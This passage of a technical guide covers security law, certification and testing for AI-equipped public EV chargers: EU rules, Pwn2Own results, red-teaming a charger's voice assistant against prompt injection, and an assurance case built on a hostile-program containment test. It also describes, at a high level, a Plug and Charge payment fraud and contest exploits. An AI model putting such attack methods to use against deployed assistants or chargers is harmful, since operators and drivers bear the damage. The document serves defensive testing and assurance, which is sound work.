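Before returning the repaired unit to service with a new key, the operator should search the stored telemetry of the other 4,999 identical chargers for the same traces, starting with the weeks before the first alarm.

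## Laws, standards and certification

When attackers compromise a charger, EU law may require the operator to warn the authorities within 24 hours, and the manufacturer may have its own reporting deadline. Other legal requirements are patchy as of December 2026. The EU's main law on secure products already requires manufacturers to report attacks but won't require them to sell secure products until December 2027. Britain's charger security rules exclude public fast chargers, and the US rule applies only to chargers built with federal money.

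It also matters who carries out the conformity assessment, the check that a product meets a law or standard. Manufacturers may assess some products themselves, but others need an outside laboratory or certifier.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists payment terminals and remotely accessible cameras among the products in scope, and chargers and kiosks meet the same definition.

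Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect a product's security. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report on a vulnerability is due 14 days after a fix is available, and the final report on an incident is due within a month. Manufacturers submit each report once, through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which passes it to a national response team.

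Manufacturers do not have to report a serious flaw that nobody has exploited. CISA knew of no attack that had used the login flaw in the XCharge C6, so a similar flaw with no known attacks would not need an early warning today. The reporting duty covers products sold before the act, even if the manufacturer no longer supports them. The fine for failing to report can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

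From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must also assess each product's cybersecurity risks, sell it with secure default settings, document its components and fix its vulnerabilities. They must keep the evidence for the authorities, who can order an insecure product off the market. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), another law firm's summary of the Commission's July guidance, explains that support must last at least five years unless the product will be in use for less time. The period must also reflect how long customers can expect to use the product, so a manufacturer that sells a charger for ten years of service would struggle to justify stopping after five.

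The law helps less if the manufacturer goes out of business. The company must warn the authorities and its users before it closes, but it doesn't have to hand over its source code or signing keys. After a closure like Enel X Way's in North America, an operator would still depend on whatever code and keys its contract had required the manufacturer to deposit with a third party.

Most manufacturers may assess their own products. The act requires stricter procedures for products it lists as "important" or "critical", and classifies each product by its core function. Neither list includes car charging, so the maker of the example charger can assess it alone, even though the charger contains a modem and a card reader. An outside body has to examine the card reader, because the Commission counts physical payment terminals as critical products.

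Chargers already on the market by December 2027 are exempt from these product requirements unless somebody substantially modifies them. According to Orrick, a modification is substantial if it alters the product's purpose, risk or compliance. Adding a voice assistant to an older charger would probably count as substantial, since it gives passers-by a new way to send input to the machine. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties, although for older products these don't cover the whole charger. An operator that installs its own assistant could therefore legally become a manufacturer.

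### Radio equipment and operators

A charger or kiosk with a modem also counts as radio equipment. Since August 2025, EU rules have required internet-connected radio equipment to avoid harming networks and to protect personal data. Equipment that handles money must also protect against fraud. A manufacturer may assess its own equipment only if it fully applies the EN 18031 series, the European standards written for these rules. The Commission accepted the part on payments with a restriction, because some of the update protections it allows are not enough on their own. A maker of payment equipment may therefore need an outside body to assess its products. The Cyber Resilience Act is due to take over these requirements in December 2027.

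Neither set of rules covers most operators' platforms. The Cyber Resilience Act covers remote processing only if the product needs it to work and the product's manufacturer designed it or is responsible for it. The Act usually does not cover a platform that an operator rents from a separate software company.

The operator itself falls under the network-security directive NIS2, which counts companies that run charging points as part of the energy sector. The directive generally applies to medium-sized and larger companies, meaning those with about 50 or more employees or with a turnover and balance sheet above €10 million. The example operator could take in up to €456 million a year and would belong to the most strictly supervised class, which authorities may inspect without waiting for an incident.

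NIS2 requires operators to manage risks, including risks from their suppliers, and makes directors responsible for approving the measures. It regulates organisations and doesn't certify devices. Each EU country applies the directive through its own law. These laws were due in October 2024, but Germany's took effect only in December 2025.

One break-in can trigger several of these laws. Suppose that on Monday at 9 a.m. the example operator confirms that attackers used an unknown flaw to copy voice recordings from 40 chargers. If the incident is significant, the operator must send the NIS2 authority a warning by Tuesday at 9 a.m. and a fuller report by Thursday at 9 a.m. It must also notify the data-protection authority by Thursday at 9 a.m., unless the breach is unlikely to harm anyone. If the operator tells the manufacturer on Wednesday and the manufacturer confirms the attack that afternoon,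 the manufacturer must send its warning by Thursday afternoon. Addleshaw Goddard notes that these laws have different thresholds and recipients, and that their deadlines are only superficially similar.

### When AI in a charger or kiosk is high-risk

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These duties include risk management, human oversight and protection against data poisoning and adversarial inputs. No other binding EU law addresses those attacks so directly, so the legal duty to protect a charger's AI against them depends largely on whether it is classed as high-risk.

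The duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses that the act lists, such as critical infrastructure and some biometrics, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

AI in a regulated product is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. A safety component is one that is meant to prevent harm or whose failure could endanger people or property. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give two examples from heating. An AI system that optimises combustion in a gas appliance is a safety component if its failure could release carbon monoxide or start a fire. An AI system that only schedules the heating is not, because its failure would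 cause discomfort or a higher bill.

The example charger's load scheduler resembles the heating schedule only because a separate controller and hardware limits stop it from overloading anything. If the manufacturer removed those protections to save money, a faulty scheduler could overheat cables, and the scheduler would become a safety component. The assistant helps users, which the amended act does not count as a safety function. It could still fail the second test if drivers relied on it to judge whether a damaged cable was safe.

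The condition about third-party assessment probably excludes the charger as well. Under the radio-equipment rules, a manufacturer may always assess electrical safety itself. It may assess network security itself only if it applies the European standards, and the Commission treats that kind of restriction as equivalent to a third-party requirement. The draft is unclear about which of the two assessments determines whether the condition is met when a product needs both.

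Under the draft, AI in critical infrastructure is high-risk only if it meets three conditions, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. The AI must be a safety component, it must serve the operation of something like road traffic or the electricity supply, and the authorities must have designated its operator a "critical entity". The same software would not be high-risk if its operator had not been designated. AI that monitors traffic and changes the lights meets the first two conditions, while AI that only analyses traffic flow fails the first.

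The difference between high-risk systems and others is sometimes small. McCann FitzGerald's examples of high-risk AI include a system that monitors critical functions by looking for anomalies in grid data. In one of its examples, the European Commission finds no direct safety function in anomaly detection whose results a human operator checks. The infrastructure category excludes systems used solely for cybersecurity, so it would not cover the intrusion detectors described earlier.

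According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, emotion recognition is high-risk. A kiosk that adjusts its offers to a customer's mood would therefore face the full duties for high-risk systems. Guessing a customer's age or gender for advertising is not high-risk, and identification in which the person knowingly takes part, such as a sensor at a door, isn't either. A number plate isn't biometric data, so a plate reader falls outside the biometric category even though its mistakes can send a bill to the wrong driver.

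Addleshaw Goddard lists real-time remote biometric identification in public places for law enforcement among the practices the act prohibits. The act allows only narrow exceptions to this ban.

The European Commission published the draft guidelines in May 2026, and Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the final version is due by the end of the year. The guidelines don't bind courts, but authorities will use them as a starting point.

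Since August 2026, companies have had to make sure people know they are talking to an AI system, unless that is obvious. This applies whatever the system's risk class. Synthetic speech also needs a machine-readable mark, and assistants already on the market in August had until 2 December to add one.

Under the EU AI Act, a manufacturer that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling the same model until its design changes significantly. Older high-risk systems used by public authorities, such as those in a city's cameras, must comply by August 2030. The Cyber Resilience Act is stricter for hardware, because every charger sold after its deadline must comply, however old the design.

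### Britain and the United States

Britain was early to adopt binding rules for chargers, but the Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021 cover chargers sold for homes and workplaces in England, Wales and Scotland, not public ones. Since December 2022 they have required unique passwords, encrypted communication, checks on software updates and a way to detect tampering. They also require a random delay in switching, of up to ten minutes by default, which is almost exactly the protection against fleet-wide switching recommended earlier for public chargers.

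The regulations exclude public chargers and chargers of 50 kilowatts or more. The example charger is both, so they do not cover it. A separate set of British rules requires public charging networks to be reliable and to accept card payments, but does not address security. A bill introduced in November 2025 proposed extending the country's network-security law to companies that can remotely control at least 300 megawatts of smart appliances. If the threshold refers to capacity, the example fleet would exceed it at 375 megawatts, although the fleet's average use is only 130 megawatts.

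The main US requirements are in the Federal Highway Administration's *National Electric Vehicle Infrastructure Standards and Requirements* (2023), which sets minimum standards for federally funded chargers. Each state must adopt physical security and cybersecurity strategies for these chargers. The rule suggests topics for the strategies, such as access control, malware detection, software updates and operation during outages, but it doesn't require chargers to pass a test or reach a set level of protection.

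The rule has remained in place through two years of political conflict over the funding tied to it. The Trump administration paused the funding in January 2025, and the Federal Highway Administration resumed the larger programme, NEVI, that August. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the government must keep running NEVI, according to EC&M's *Planned National EV Charging Network Buildout Takes a Hit*. The Congressional Research Service's *Implementation of Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Programs* (2026) reports that a smaller grant programme was still paused in June 2026 and that Congress was considering bills to end both programmes.

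New guidance from the U.S. Department of Transportation dropped policies that no statute clearly requires, but the Federal Highway Administration's 2023 standards were still in the federal code in February 2026. The Department of Transportation has also proposed requiring that up to 100 percent of a funded charger's components, measured by cost, be American-made, partly on cybersecurity grounds. Like the European dispute over Chinese inverters, the proposal concerns who makes the parts and does not address whether anyone has tested them.

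The rule applies to few charging stations. By June 2026, an estimated 183 NEVI-funded stations had opened, about one in 440 of the country's 80,479 public charging stations.

NIST's 2023 security profile for fast charging is public and voluntary. It is based on the general framework of security outcomes that US organisations use, which is grouped under headings such as protecting, detecting and recovering, and it identifies the outcomes that matter most for fast charging. An operator can use it to find gaps in its security programme, but there is no certification for it. NIST has since revised the framework, so the profile no longer matches it exactly.

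### What the standards examine

A certificate helps a buyer only if the buyer knows what the examiner checked. The standards below all apply to some part of a charger, but examiners check very different things under each one.

IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial control equipment, rates protection by the type of attacker it should withstand. Level 1 covers casual or accidental misuse, and level 2 covers deliberate attacks with simple means. Level 3 covers attackers with specialist knowledge and moderate resources, and level 4 covers those with extensive resources and strong motivation, such as a state intelligence service. An examiner checks seven areas, including user identification, system integrity and availability, and a product can reach a different level in each. For devices such as charging controllers, protection against physical tampering is required only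 from level 2, so level 1 is too low for a machine in a car park. Another part of the series covers how the manufacturer develops its software.

Payment-terminal approval covers much less of the machine but involves far more aggressive testing. The card companies' joint standards body requires an accredited laboratory to try to open the terminal, extract its keys or capture a PIN. The laboratory scores each attack by the time, skill and equipment it needs, and the terminal fails if an attack is too easy. The approval applies to particular hardware and firmware versions and eventually expires. It doesn't cover the charger's screen, which can show a fraudulent payment code even when the terminal is approved.

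OCPP certification tests whether a charger and a platform use the protocol correctly. The Open Charge Alliance, which maintains OCPP, has independent laboratories run a fixed set of message exchanges. The advanced security functions are a separate part of the certificate, and buyers should check that it includes them. The laboratories don't try to break in, so a certified charger could still crash when it receives an overlong message.

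The nearest thing to a general security standard for AI is TS 104 223 from the European standards body ETSI, which has since turned it into a European Standard, EN 304 223. Its 13 principles cover a model's life from design to disposal. Developers should, for example, assess threats such as data poisoning and prompt injection, document their data and prompts, test before release and monitor afterwards. The standard sets requirements for how people work but doesn't limit how often prompt injection may succeed, so two compliant assistants could differ greatly in how easily a stranger can mislead them.

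### Two voluntary frameworks

The nine agencies' joint guidance on AI in operational technology acknowledges part of this gap. In CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the agencies write that current AI standards mostly suit office systems and not equipment that controls physical processes. They offer four principles instead:

- Understand AI, including its particular risks, and train staff so that they keep the skills to work without it.
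- Consider whether the job needs AI at all, and whether an established method would do it.
- Establish governance, with clear responsibilities and tests on separate equipment before live use.
- Embed oversight and failsafes, with thresholds at which the system returns to ordinary automation.

A charger company is more likely to skip the second principle than any other. Dividing 300 kilowatts among four cars takes only simple arithmetic, so a learned scheduler is justified only if it does something more, such as predicting arrivals well enough to shorten queues. The agencies also advise buyers to secure the right to switch off a product's AI features and to require vendors to tell them about signs that the AI can give improper advice, but all of this guidance is voluntary.

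The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's guidance on edge AI has three pillars. One is protecting against attackers who use AI, mainly by monitoring for unusual behaviour. Another is protecting the AI system, from the bill of materials to signed models. The last is protecting users and business processes, which covers privacy, human control and safety that doesn't depend on AI. The Centre's monitoring advice includes separate, simpler steps for small organisations. The Centre also asks every organisation to classify its devices as safety-critical, business-critical or operational.

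The Centre's guidance also covers disposal, which product certificates rarely address. When a device retires, the Centre wants the operator to wipe it, check that the wipe worked and revoke its credentials. If the storage is encrypted, destroying the key is enough to make the data unreadable. Researchers learned how Flock Safety's cameras worked from second-hand units, so a public device's security also depends on its disposal contract.

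### The example charger under the rules

The table assumes that the manufacturer sells the example charger in the EU and that a company of the example operator's size runs it.

| Part | Rule or standard | Who assesses it | What happens to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole charger and its software | Cyber Resilience Act, for units sold from December 2027 | The manufacturer | The risk assessment must include the models, but no outsider checks it |
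| Modem and network functions | Radio-equipment security rules, since August 2025 | The manufacturer if it fully applies the standards, otherwise an outside body | Not examined separately |
| Card reader | Payment-terminal approval | An accredited laboratory | None to examine |
| Main computer and power controller | IEC 62443, voluntary | A certifier, if the manufacturer hires one | Model files count as software; nobody tests the answers |
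| Link to the platform | OCPP certification, voluntary | An independent laboratory | None to examine |
| Operator's platform and staff | NIS2 | The operator, under a national authority | Part of general risk management |
| Load scheduler | AI Act, from August 2028 if high-risk | Probably nobody, because the separate controller prevents harm | Not examined |
| Assistant | AI Act duty to disclose that it is AI, since August 2026 | The companies that supply and use it | Disclosure only; no test for prompt injection |
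| Parking camera | Data-protection law | The operator, under the data-protection authority | The law covers the pictures, but sets no error rate for the model |

Outsiders examine the card reader most thoroughly, because the card companies bear part of the cost of fraud and can refuse to connect an unapproved terminal. No outside party has a similar financial stake in the three AI functions or similar power over them. From December 2027 the manufacturer will have to consider these functions in its own risk assessment, and a high-risk classification would add the AI Act's duties. Until then, an operator that wants evidence about the assistant or the camera has to require it in the contract or produce it itself.

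If a product with high-risk AI meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements, the law treats it as also meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the manufacturer's declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act covers them. This saves some paperwork, but unless authorities read the declaration closely, a self-assessment mainly about passwords and updates could be accepted in place of an assessment of the model.

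### Binding defaults or fewer rules

Germany's BSI found in a report that operators often apply charging security only in part, and it wants security by design and by default to become mandatory. Kerstin Andreae of the energy association BDEW told heise online that the industry needs clearer, better coordinated rules without double regulation. She pointed out that different rules apply in parallel because cars are connected products, charging stations belong to energy networks, and many car batteries together can act as a power plant. The carmakers' association VDA said its members already build security into development and production. It wants the whole chain to implement standards in a compatible way.

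Operators mostly encrypted communication over the charging cable only when Plug and Charge required it, so more voluntary guidance would probably change little. This evidence favours the BSI's position.

Andreae's complaint about overlap is also fair, as the break-in with three reports shows. But most of the duplication is in reporting and classification, and lawmakers can reduce it without weakening the requirements for chargers. The EU has proposed a single entry point for incident reports. Addleshaw Goddard cautions that this would merge only the reporting channel and leave the thresholds and deadlines unchanged.

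The rules overlap, but they also leave gaps. Vehicle approval rules govern security in the car and the Cyber Resilience Act will govern it in the charger, but neither requires testing the two together. The radio attack on the cable succeeded at the connection between them.

Binding rules won't end unencrypted charging quickly. An EU rule requires new public chargers to support ISO 15118-20, the version of the charging standard with compulsory encryption, from January 2027, but those chargers will still have to serve older cars that don't support it. The Cyber Resilience Act lets a manufacturer depart from a requirement that conflicts with mandatory interoperability if it documents the risk and adds other protections. A company that refused unencrypted sessions on its own would turn away paying drivers, so companies need a common end date, which the EU hasn't set.

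## Testing a device and arguing that it is secure enough

No outside party is required to test the example charger's assistant, parking camera or load scheduler, so the operator has to arrange the tests itself and then decide what the results justify.

### Five kinds of test

Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses before someone else does. A charger needs several forms of it because faults can be in the design, the hardware or the operator's platform, or exist only at a particular car park.

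Document review is the cheapest method. The reviewer reads the design, the bill of materials, the update procedure and, if the manufacturer agrees, the source code. This is a good way to find protections missing from the design. If no document explains how each unit gets its own key, for example, the units probably share one. Sheppard and colleagues divide a charger's exposure into four interfaces, which make a useful checklist: the charging connector, the driver's controls and payment, the internet connection, and the maintenance access. But documents describe the intended design, so a review can miss faults in the built charger, such as a debugging port that the factory left active.

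A laboratory attack on a bought unit finds such mistakes because the testers can drill into the unit, solder to it and destroy it. It also measures the effort an attack takes, such as the 12 hours that ivision needed for Phoenix Contact's charging controller. The testers should have two units so that they can try secrets copied from one on the other. Both should be taken from service on the street and have current firmware. Otherwise the supplier could object to the results, just as Flock Safety could object that the camera Gaines tested had never been in service.

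Testing the operator's platform is more delicate because drivers are using it. The testers can use ordinary customer accounts and a few chargers that the operator has taken out of public service to check whether one account or charger can act on another, which is the flaw Shi demonstrated in Shanghai. Tests that flood the platform with requests or send a command to the whole fleet have to run on a copy, which may differ from the original in a setting that affects the result. The companies that host and supply the platform also have to agree to the testing in writing.

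To test the assistant, the operator hires a red team, people who act as hostile customers and change tactics when an attack fails. The team needs goals, because otherwise its report will be one percentage that mixes harmless and serious results. Making the assistant swear is embarrassing, whereas making it start a charging session means that the separation inside the charger has failed. The list of actions the assistant should never be able to trigger can serve as the goals. The team should also get a copy of the model, because a thief with a stolen unit would have one.

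Field inspection checks whether the machines on the street match the one in the laboratory. Löw and colleagues built a portable device that imitates a car, negotiates with a charger and breaks off before any power flows. Since they couldn't visit tens of thousands of charging points, they grouped the German ones by operator and manufacturer, tested stations in the largest groups and assumed that every point in a group has the same configuration. They checked this assumption on 16 stations from three operators and on 25 that Szakály and colleagues had measured, and found no exceptions. The evidence is a little weaker than these counts imply because the three Ionity stations among the 16 came from three different manufacturers, so they can't show that stations in the same group share a configuration.

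The groups with encryption belonged to only three operators, Aral, Allego and Ionity. These groups make up 27.4 percent of the charging points that the tests covered and 14.2 percent of all charging points in Germany. Because the tests covered only about half of the country's points, the national share with encryption could be anywhere from 14 to 62 percent. Löw and colleagues expect it to be below 27 percent, because small operators rarely offer Plug and Charge and are under-represented in their sample.

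An operator inspecting its own fleet has an easier job because it can choose sites at random. If 59 random sites all match their factory records, the operator can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of its sites differ (0.95^59 is just under 0.05). But the example operator has 1,250 sites, so inspecting 59 would almost certainly miss a single charger that a thief had altered.

### Pwn2Own Automotive

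The best public record of laboratory attacks on chargers comes from Pwn2Own Automotive, a contest held in Tokyo every January since 2024. Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys undisclosed flaws from researchers and reports them to the manufacturers, runs the contest with the security company VicOne. Each team gets a limited time to take over a device it has studied beforehand.

The organiser's daily results are in Childs's *Pwn2Own Automotive 2024* (2024), *Pwn2Own Automotive 2025* (2025) and *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* (2026). In the table, successful attacks include those that used a previously reported flaw. The last two columns cover every target, including car entertainment systems.

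| Year | Attempts on chargers | Attacks that worked | Share | New flaws, all targets | Prizes, all targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 29, plus one withdrawn | 23 | 79% | 49 | $1,323,750 |
| 2025 | 24 | 20 | 83% | 49 | $886,250 |
| 2026 | 35 | 30 | 86% | 76 | $1,047,000 |
| Total | 88 | 73 | 83% | 174 | $3,257,000 |

Many of the chargers were slow home models, but in 2026 the contest added a public fast charger, the Alpitronic HYC50, and all four attempts on it worked. According to Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Automotive Returns to Tokyo with Expanded Chargers and More* (2025), the rules offered two ways to attack it. In "Lab Mode" the door was open and contestants could reach the internal ports. In "Field Mode" the door stayed closed, and they could use only the charging connector, the contactless reader or the touchscreen. Childs reports that the team Fuzzware.io succeeded in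 Field Mode by exploiting a single memory error. For a public charger, this is the most worrying result of the three years, because drivers can touch all three parts.

Contestants have shown no clear sign of running out of flaws to find, even after repeated testing. In 2024, five of eight attempts on an earlier model of Phoenix Contact's controller worked, according to Childs's daily lists. In 2025 and 2026, all ten attempts on its successor worked. In 2026, contestants attacked a home charger called the Grizzl-E twelve times and succeeded ten times. Eight of those ten attacks reused at least one known flaw, but the last successful attack, on the final day, used a new flaw.

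The 83 percent doesn't measure the chance that an attack on a charger will succeed, because people who found nothing rarely compete. VicOne's *Tesla and Alpitronic Named Title Sponsors for Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* explains that contestants have to submit a paper on their method when they register. Suppose 100 teams each spend a month on a charger, 20 find a way in and register, and 17 of those succeed in the time allowed. The contest would show a success rate of 85 percent, although only 17 of the 100 teams succeeded.

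Contest conditions also help the attacker. Nine days before the 2026 contest, the organiser, Zero Day Initiative, published *The Alpitronic HYC50 Hardware Teardown for Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* (2026), a guide to the fast charger's circuit boards. Contestants don't risk arrest or a wasted journey, and they can earn up to $60,000 for one charger. *Revealing the Targets and Rules for the First Pwn2Own Automotive* (Gorenc, 2023) lists encouraging research and manufacturers' participation among the contest's aims, but not measuring crime.

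Counts of flaws are a poor guide to how often strangers attack chargers on the street. Infosecurity Magazine's *Pwn2Own Hackers Find 32 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities on Day One* (2026) cites Google's figures for all kinds of software: 10,740 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in August 2026, against an average of 18 a month that attackers were exploiting, or about one in 600. The exploited figure includes only attacks that somebody noticed, though, and attacks on unattended devices are among the least likely to be noticed.

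The contest leaves out some attacks that matter for a fleet. The fast-charger rules excluded interception, software downgrades, the mobile connection and the payment terminal. No published charger result describes an attack on an AI model. Buyers shouldn't hold the results against Alpitronic, which supplied its own product as a target, because a manufacturer whose charger never appears in Tokyo has no failures there. The contest does show that skilled people who buy a charger and spend some weeks on it can usually take it over. Operators should plan on that basis, even if none of their own chargers is ever taken over.

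### What a clean result means

A test that finds nothing is harder to interpret than one that finds a flaw. Suppose a red team tries 300 times to make the assistant break a rule and fails every time. If the tries were independent, a true success rate above about 1 percent would produce this result less than 5 percent of the time. As with staged updates, the result therefore supports a rate below roughly 1 percent per try (3 divided by the number of tries).

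If 1% of hostile tries succeed, the example fleet, assumed earlier to face 50 a day, would see one success about every two days. Over ten years it would face 182,500 tries, and to support a claim that no more than one would succeed, the red team would need about 547,500 tries without a success. A computer could run that many, but the value of the result would still depend on whether the tries resembled what real attackers do.

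The assumption most likely to fail is that the tries are independent. If the 300 tries were 30 sentences, each spoken in ten voices, and the wording determines the outcome, the team has effectively made only 30 tries. The limit then rises to 9.5 percent, or nearly five successes a day. Testing only one kind of attack is just as misleading. In the experiments by Samarakoon and colleagues, planted notes with a friendly greeting never worked, so a tester who tried only those could have reported no successful attacks after any number of tries.

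Attackers also learn from one another. If a driver finds a sentence that works and posts a video, the next day's 50 pranksters will use that sentence, and the success rate will jump from under 1 percent to nearly 100 percent. A test estimates the success rate only for the attacks the testers thought of, and that estimate holds only until someone publishes a better attack.

An expert's failure to break into a device is also weak evidence that it is secure. Bieri (2026), in *Pwn2Own Tokyo 2026*, recounts why his team from Compass Security failed on stage in 2025. The network address at the contest was longer than the one the team had practised with, which made its attack data one byte too long. The car entertainment system was still vulnerable, and a year later the team broke into a newer model from the same maker.

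A report on a test that found no flaws should state how many different approaches the team tried, for how many hours and with what access, and how close it came to succeeding. If an operator can afford two teams, it should keep them apart and compare their lists. Suppose the first team finds six flaws, the second finds five, and three appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably finds about half of all flaws. Since it found five, the total is probably about ten. Together the teams have found eight, which leaves about two. Easy flaws turn up on both lists more often than hard ones, so the real number left is probably larger.

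### An assurance case for the example charger

All these results are partial, and someone has to combine them into a decision. An assurance case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is secure enough for a stated use. It has four parts. The claim is a statement that could turn out to be false. The evidence is what someone measured or inspected, and the argument explains why it supports the claim. The rebuttal is a specific reason the claim might still fail, included so that the document isn't one-sided.

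The security case for the example charger starts with the claim that opening one unit, or misleading its assistant, cannot harm people or other units. The table breaks this claim into six smaller ones that are easier to test.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit's secrets give no control of another | Each unit has its own key, and the platform accepts from that key only that unit's messages | A laboratory copies everything from one unit and tries it on a second unit and on the platform | A platform update could remove the check unnoticed (**weakest link**) |
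| Copied models give no control of other units | Misleading inputs work everywhere, but a misled model can cause only speech or a picture for staff to review | A red team with the models attacks a second unit | Someone may later connect the parking camera directly to fines |
| A misled assistant can only speak | It runs as a separate program with no route to power, prices or payment | Testers replace it with a program that attempts every forbidden action | A flaw in the operating system could let the program escape |
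| False speech cannot injure a driver | Fixed messages cover smoke, heat and damage, and the charger tests the cable's insulation before each session | Hundreds of recorded danger reports, in many accents and with traffic noise | The speech recogniser may miss the report, and a driver may trust the assistant over the screen |
| Control of the main computer cannot injure a driver | A separate controller and hardware limits cap voltage, current and temperature | Testers take over the main computer and request dangerous values, with measuring equipment in place of a car | The controller may have its own flaw, which leaves only the hardware limits |
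| An open cabinet does not electrocute a passer-by | A door switch cuts the output, and an inner cover encloses the incoming supply | Inspection and measurement with the door open | A thief with tools can remove the inner cover |

The strongest evidence comes from replacing the assistant with a hostile program and checking whether it can do any harm. Because this test assumes that the model has failed completely, uncertainty about attack success rates hardly matters. The result also remains valid when the manufacturer installs a new model, provided the permissions stay the same.

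The claim about false speech has no such test, because it partly depends on a model recognising that a driver is describing danger. Its evidence is statistical and has the same limits as the 300 tries. This is tolerable because the insulation test and the temperature limits work whether or not anyone speaks.

Two objections show that the top claim is too broad. One is a fraud that Löw and three others presented in August, which *Attacker charges, someone else pays* (Laskov, 2026) describes as still unfixed. In Plug and Charge, the car approves the payment, but nothing ties that approval to a particular charging station. An attacker with a valid certificate from one charger can connect a fake charger to a parked car and make its owner pay for the attacker's charging session elsewhere. So if the example charger supports Plug and Charge, an attacker who opens one unit can make a driver who has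 never used it pay. Separate keys don't prevent this, because the cars accept any valid certificate.

The other objection is that an attack on one charger could affect the others at its site. The four chargers at a site exchange messages to share their power, and ivision thought a flaw in the Phoenix Contact controller could probably disable every charger at a location through such a connection. Nothing in the table rules this out. Given both objections, the claim should be narrower: opening one unit or misleading its assistant cannot injure members of the public or give anyone control of units at other sites.

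The weakest part of the narrower claim is the platform's check on each key. If it fails, an attacker with one opened charger may be able to impersonate all 5,000. Evidence that the check works also goes out of date fastest, since the platform may change every week while the laboratory tests it once a year. An inexpensive remedy is to keep two test chargers on the live platform and have each try every night to send messages under the other's name, so that the operator learns by morning if the platform accepts one.

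The operator then has to write down the residual risk, the risk that remains after the chosen protections are in place. For this charger it would include:

- one site out of service, at up to €1,000 a day for four chargers
- false or offensive answers from the assistant, perhaps several a day across the fleet
- payment fraud against drivers, if the operator offers Plug and Charge
- injury to a thief who dismantles a live unit
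- a failure of the platform's check, at up to €1.25 million for each day the whole fleet is down

For the last item, if the operator thinks there is a one-in-fifty chance each year of losing one day, the expected loss is €25,000 a year, a seventh of the €175,000 it might lose to cable thieves. The operator should label the one-in-fifty figure as a guess in the case. A named director should accept the list, with a date, so that it is clear later who decided and what they knew.

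### The charge of confirmation bias

The people who write such a case usually want it to succeed. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that asking developers to show that their system is safe invites confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what they already believe. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that those involved had missed the key dangers, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with some thirty years of service was safe anyway.

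At the 2024 Tokyo contest, a team exploited a flaw in a product from Alpine, which makes car entertainment systems. According to Childs, Alpine left the flaw unfixed because it had classed the flaw as "Sharing the Risk" under a vehicle-security standard. Two teams used the same flaw on the first day of the 2025 contest, and a third used it on the second. Alpine had apparently completed the paperwork, but its customers bore the risk it had accepted.

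Defenders reply that people hold the belief anyway, and that writing it down lets someone else attack it. Some also use a different method, eliminative argumentation, which John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed at Carnegie Mellon University. In this method, confidence in a claim grows only as people remove specific reasons to doubt it, so another test result that is merely consistent with the claim adds nothing. The case for the example charger is convincing only where it follows this approach. The certificate fraud and the shared site network forced a narrower claim, and no amount of supporting evidence would have revealed either problem.

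This reply is convincing only if somebody looks for the objections. The manufacturer shouldn't write the rebuttals, and the person who does shouldn't lose money if the charger fails. The operator should also set the pass marks before it sees any results, so that a disappointing result is harder to explain away. CISA and ASD's ACSC illustrate this with an imaginary company that wants AI to predict generator failures. The company decides in advance that the system must give 30 days' warning and that its data collection may use at most 80 percent of the network's capacity.

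### Who answers for what

An assurance case also needs an owner for each claim. The nine agencies compare AI in operational technology to cloud computing, where customer and provider each look after part of the system, and they want the division stated clearly in advance. For the example charger it could look like this:

| Party | Answers for | Must tell the others about |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Separate keys, the power controller, hardware limits, signed updates | New flaws, changed parts or models, the end of support |
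| Operator | The whole case, platform permissions, monitoring, the residual risk | Incidents, new uses of the AI, new sites |
| Site owner | Lighting, the electrical room, prompt reports of damage | Building work, changes to the site's network or to who can reach the charger |
| Model supplier | The model's origin, training record and known weaknesses | New versions, poisoned data, withdrawal of the model |

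The operator is responsible for the whole security case because only it sees all the sites, but it can't inspect the security chip or retrain the model. Its contracts therefore have to require suppliers to hand over their evidence, including test reports that show failures. Flock Safety published only a summary of its testers' work, so outsiders had little to check.

Two of these roles can easily go unfilled. Many manufacturers download their speech or vision model for free under a licence with no guarantees, so no supplier will send them warnings and they have to take on the model supplier's duties. The operator may also rent its platform from a software company that isn't in the table, and the weakest part of the security argument then depends on that company. It needs its own row and contract terms, starting with permission for the nightly test.

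### What reopens the case

An assurance case applies to a particular version of the system in a particular place. When the model changes, the manufacturer has to repeat the regression tests and red-teaming to re-establish the claims about copied models and false speech. The claim that the assistant can only speak doesn't need to be re-established unless the new model also gets new permissions. This is a practical reason to base as much of the case as possible on separation inside the charger and as little as possible on the model's behaviour.

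A new flaw in a part reopens every claim whose evidence relied on that part. For example, a published weakness in the security chip immediately removes support for the claim about separate keys, even if no attacker has used the weakness. The operator can find the affected claims quickly if each claim lists the parts it depends on, using their names from the bill of materials.

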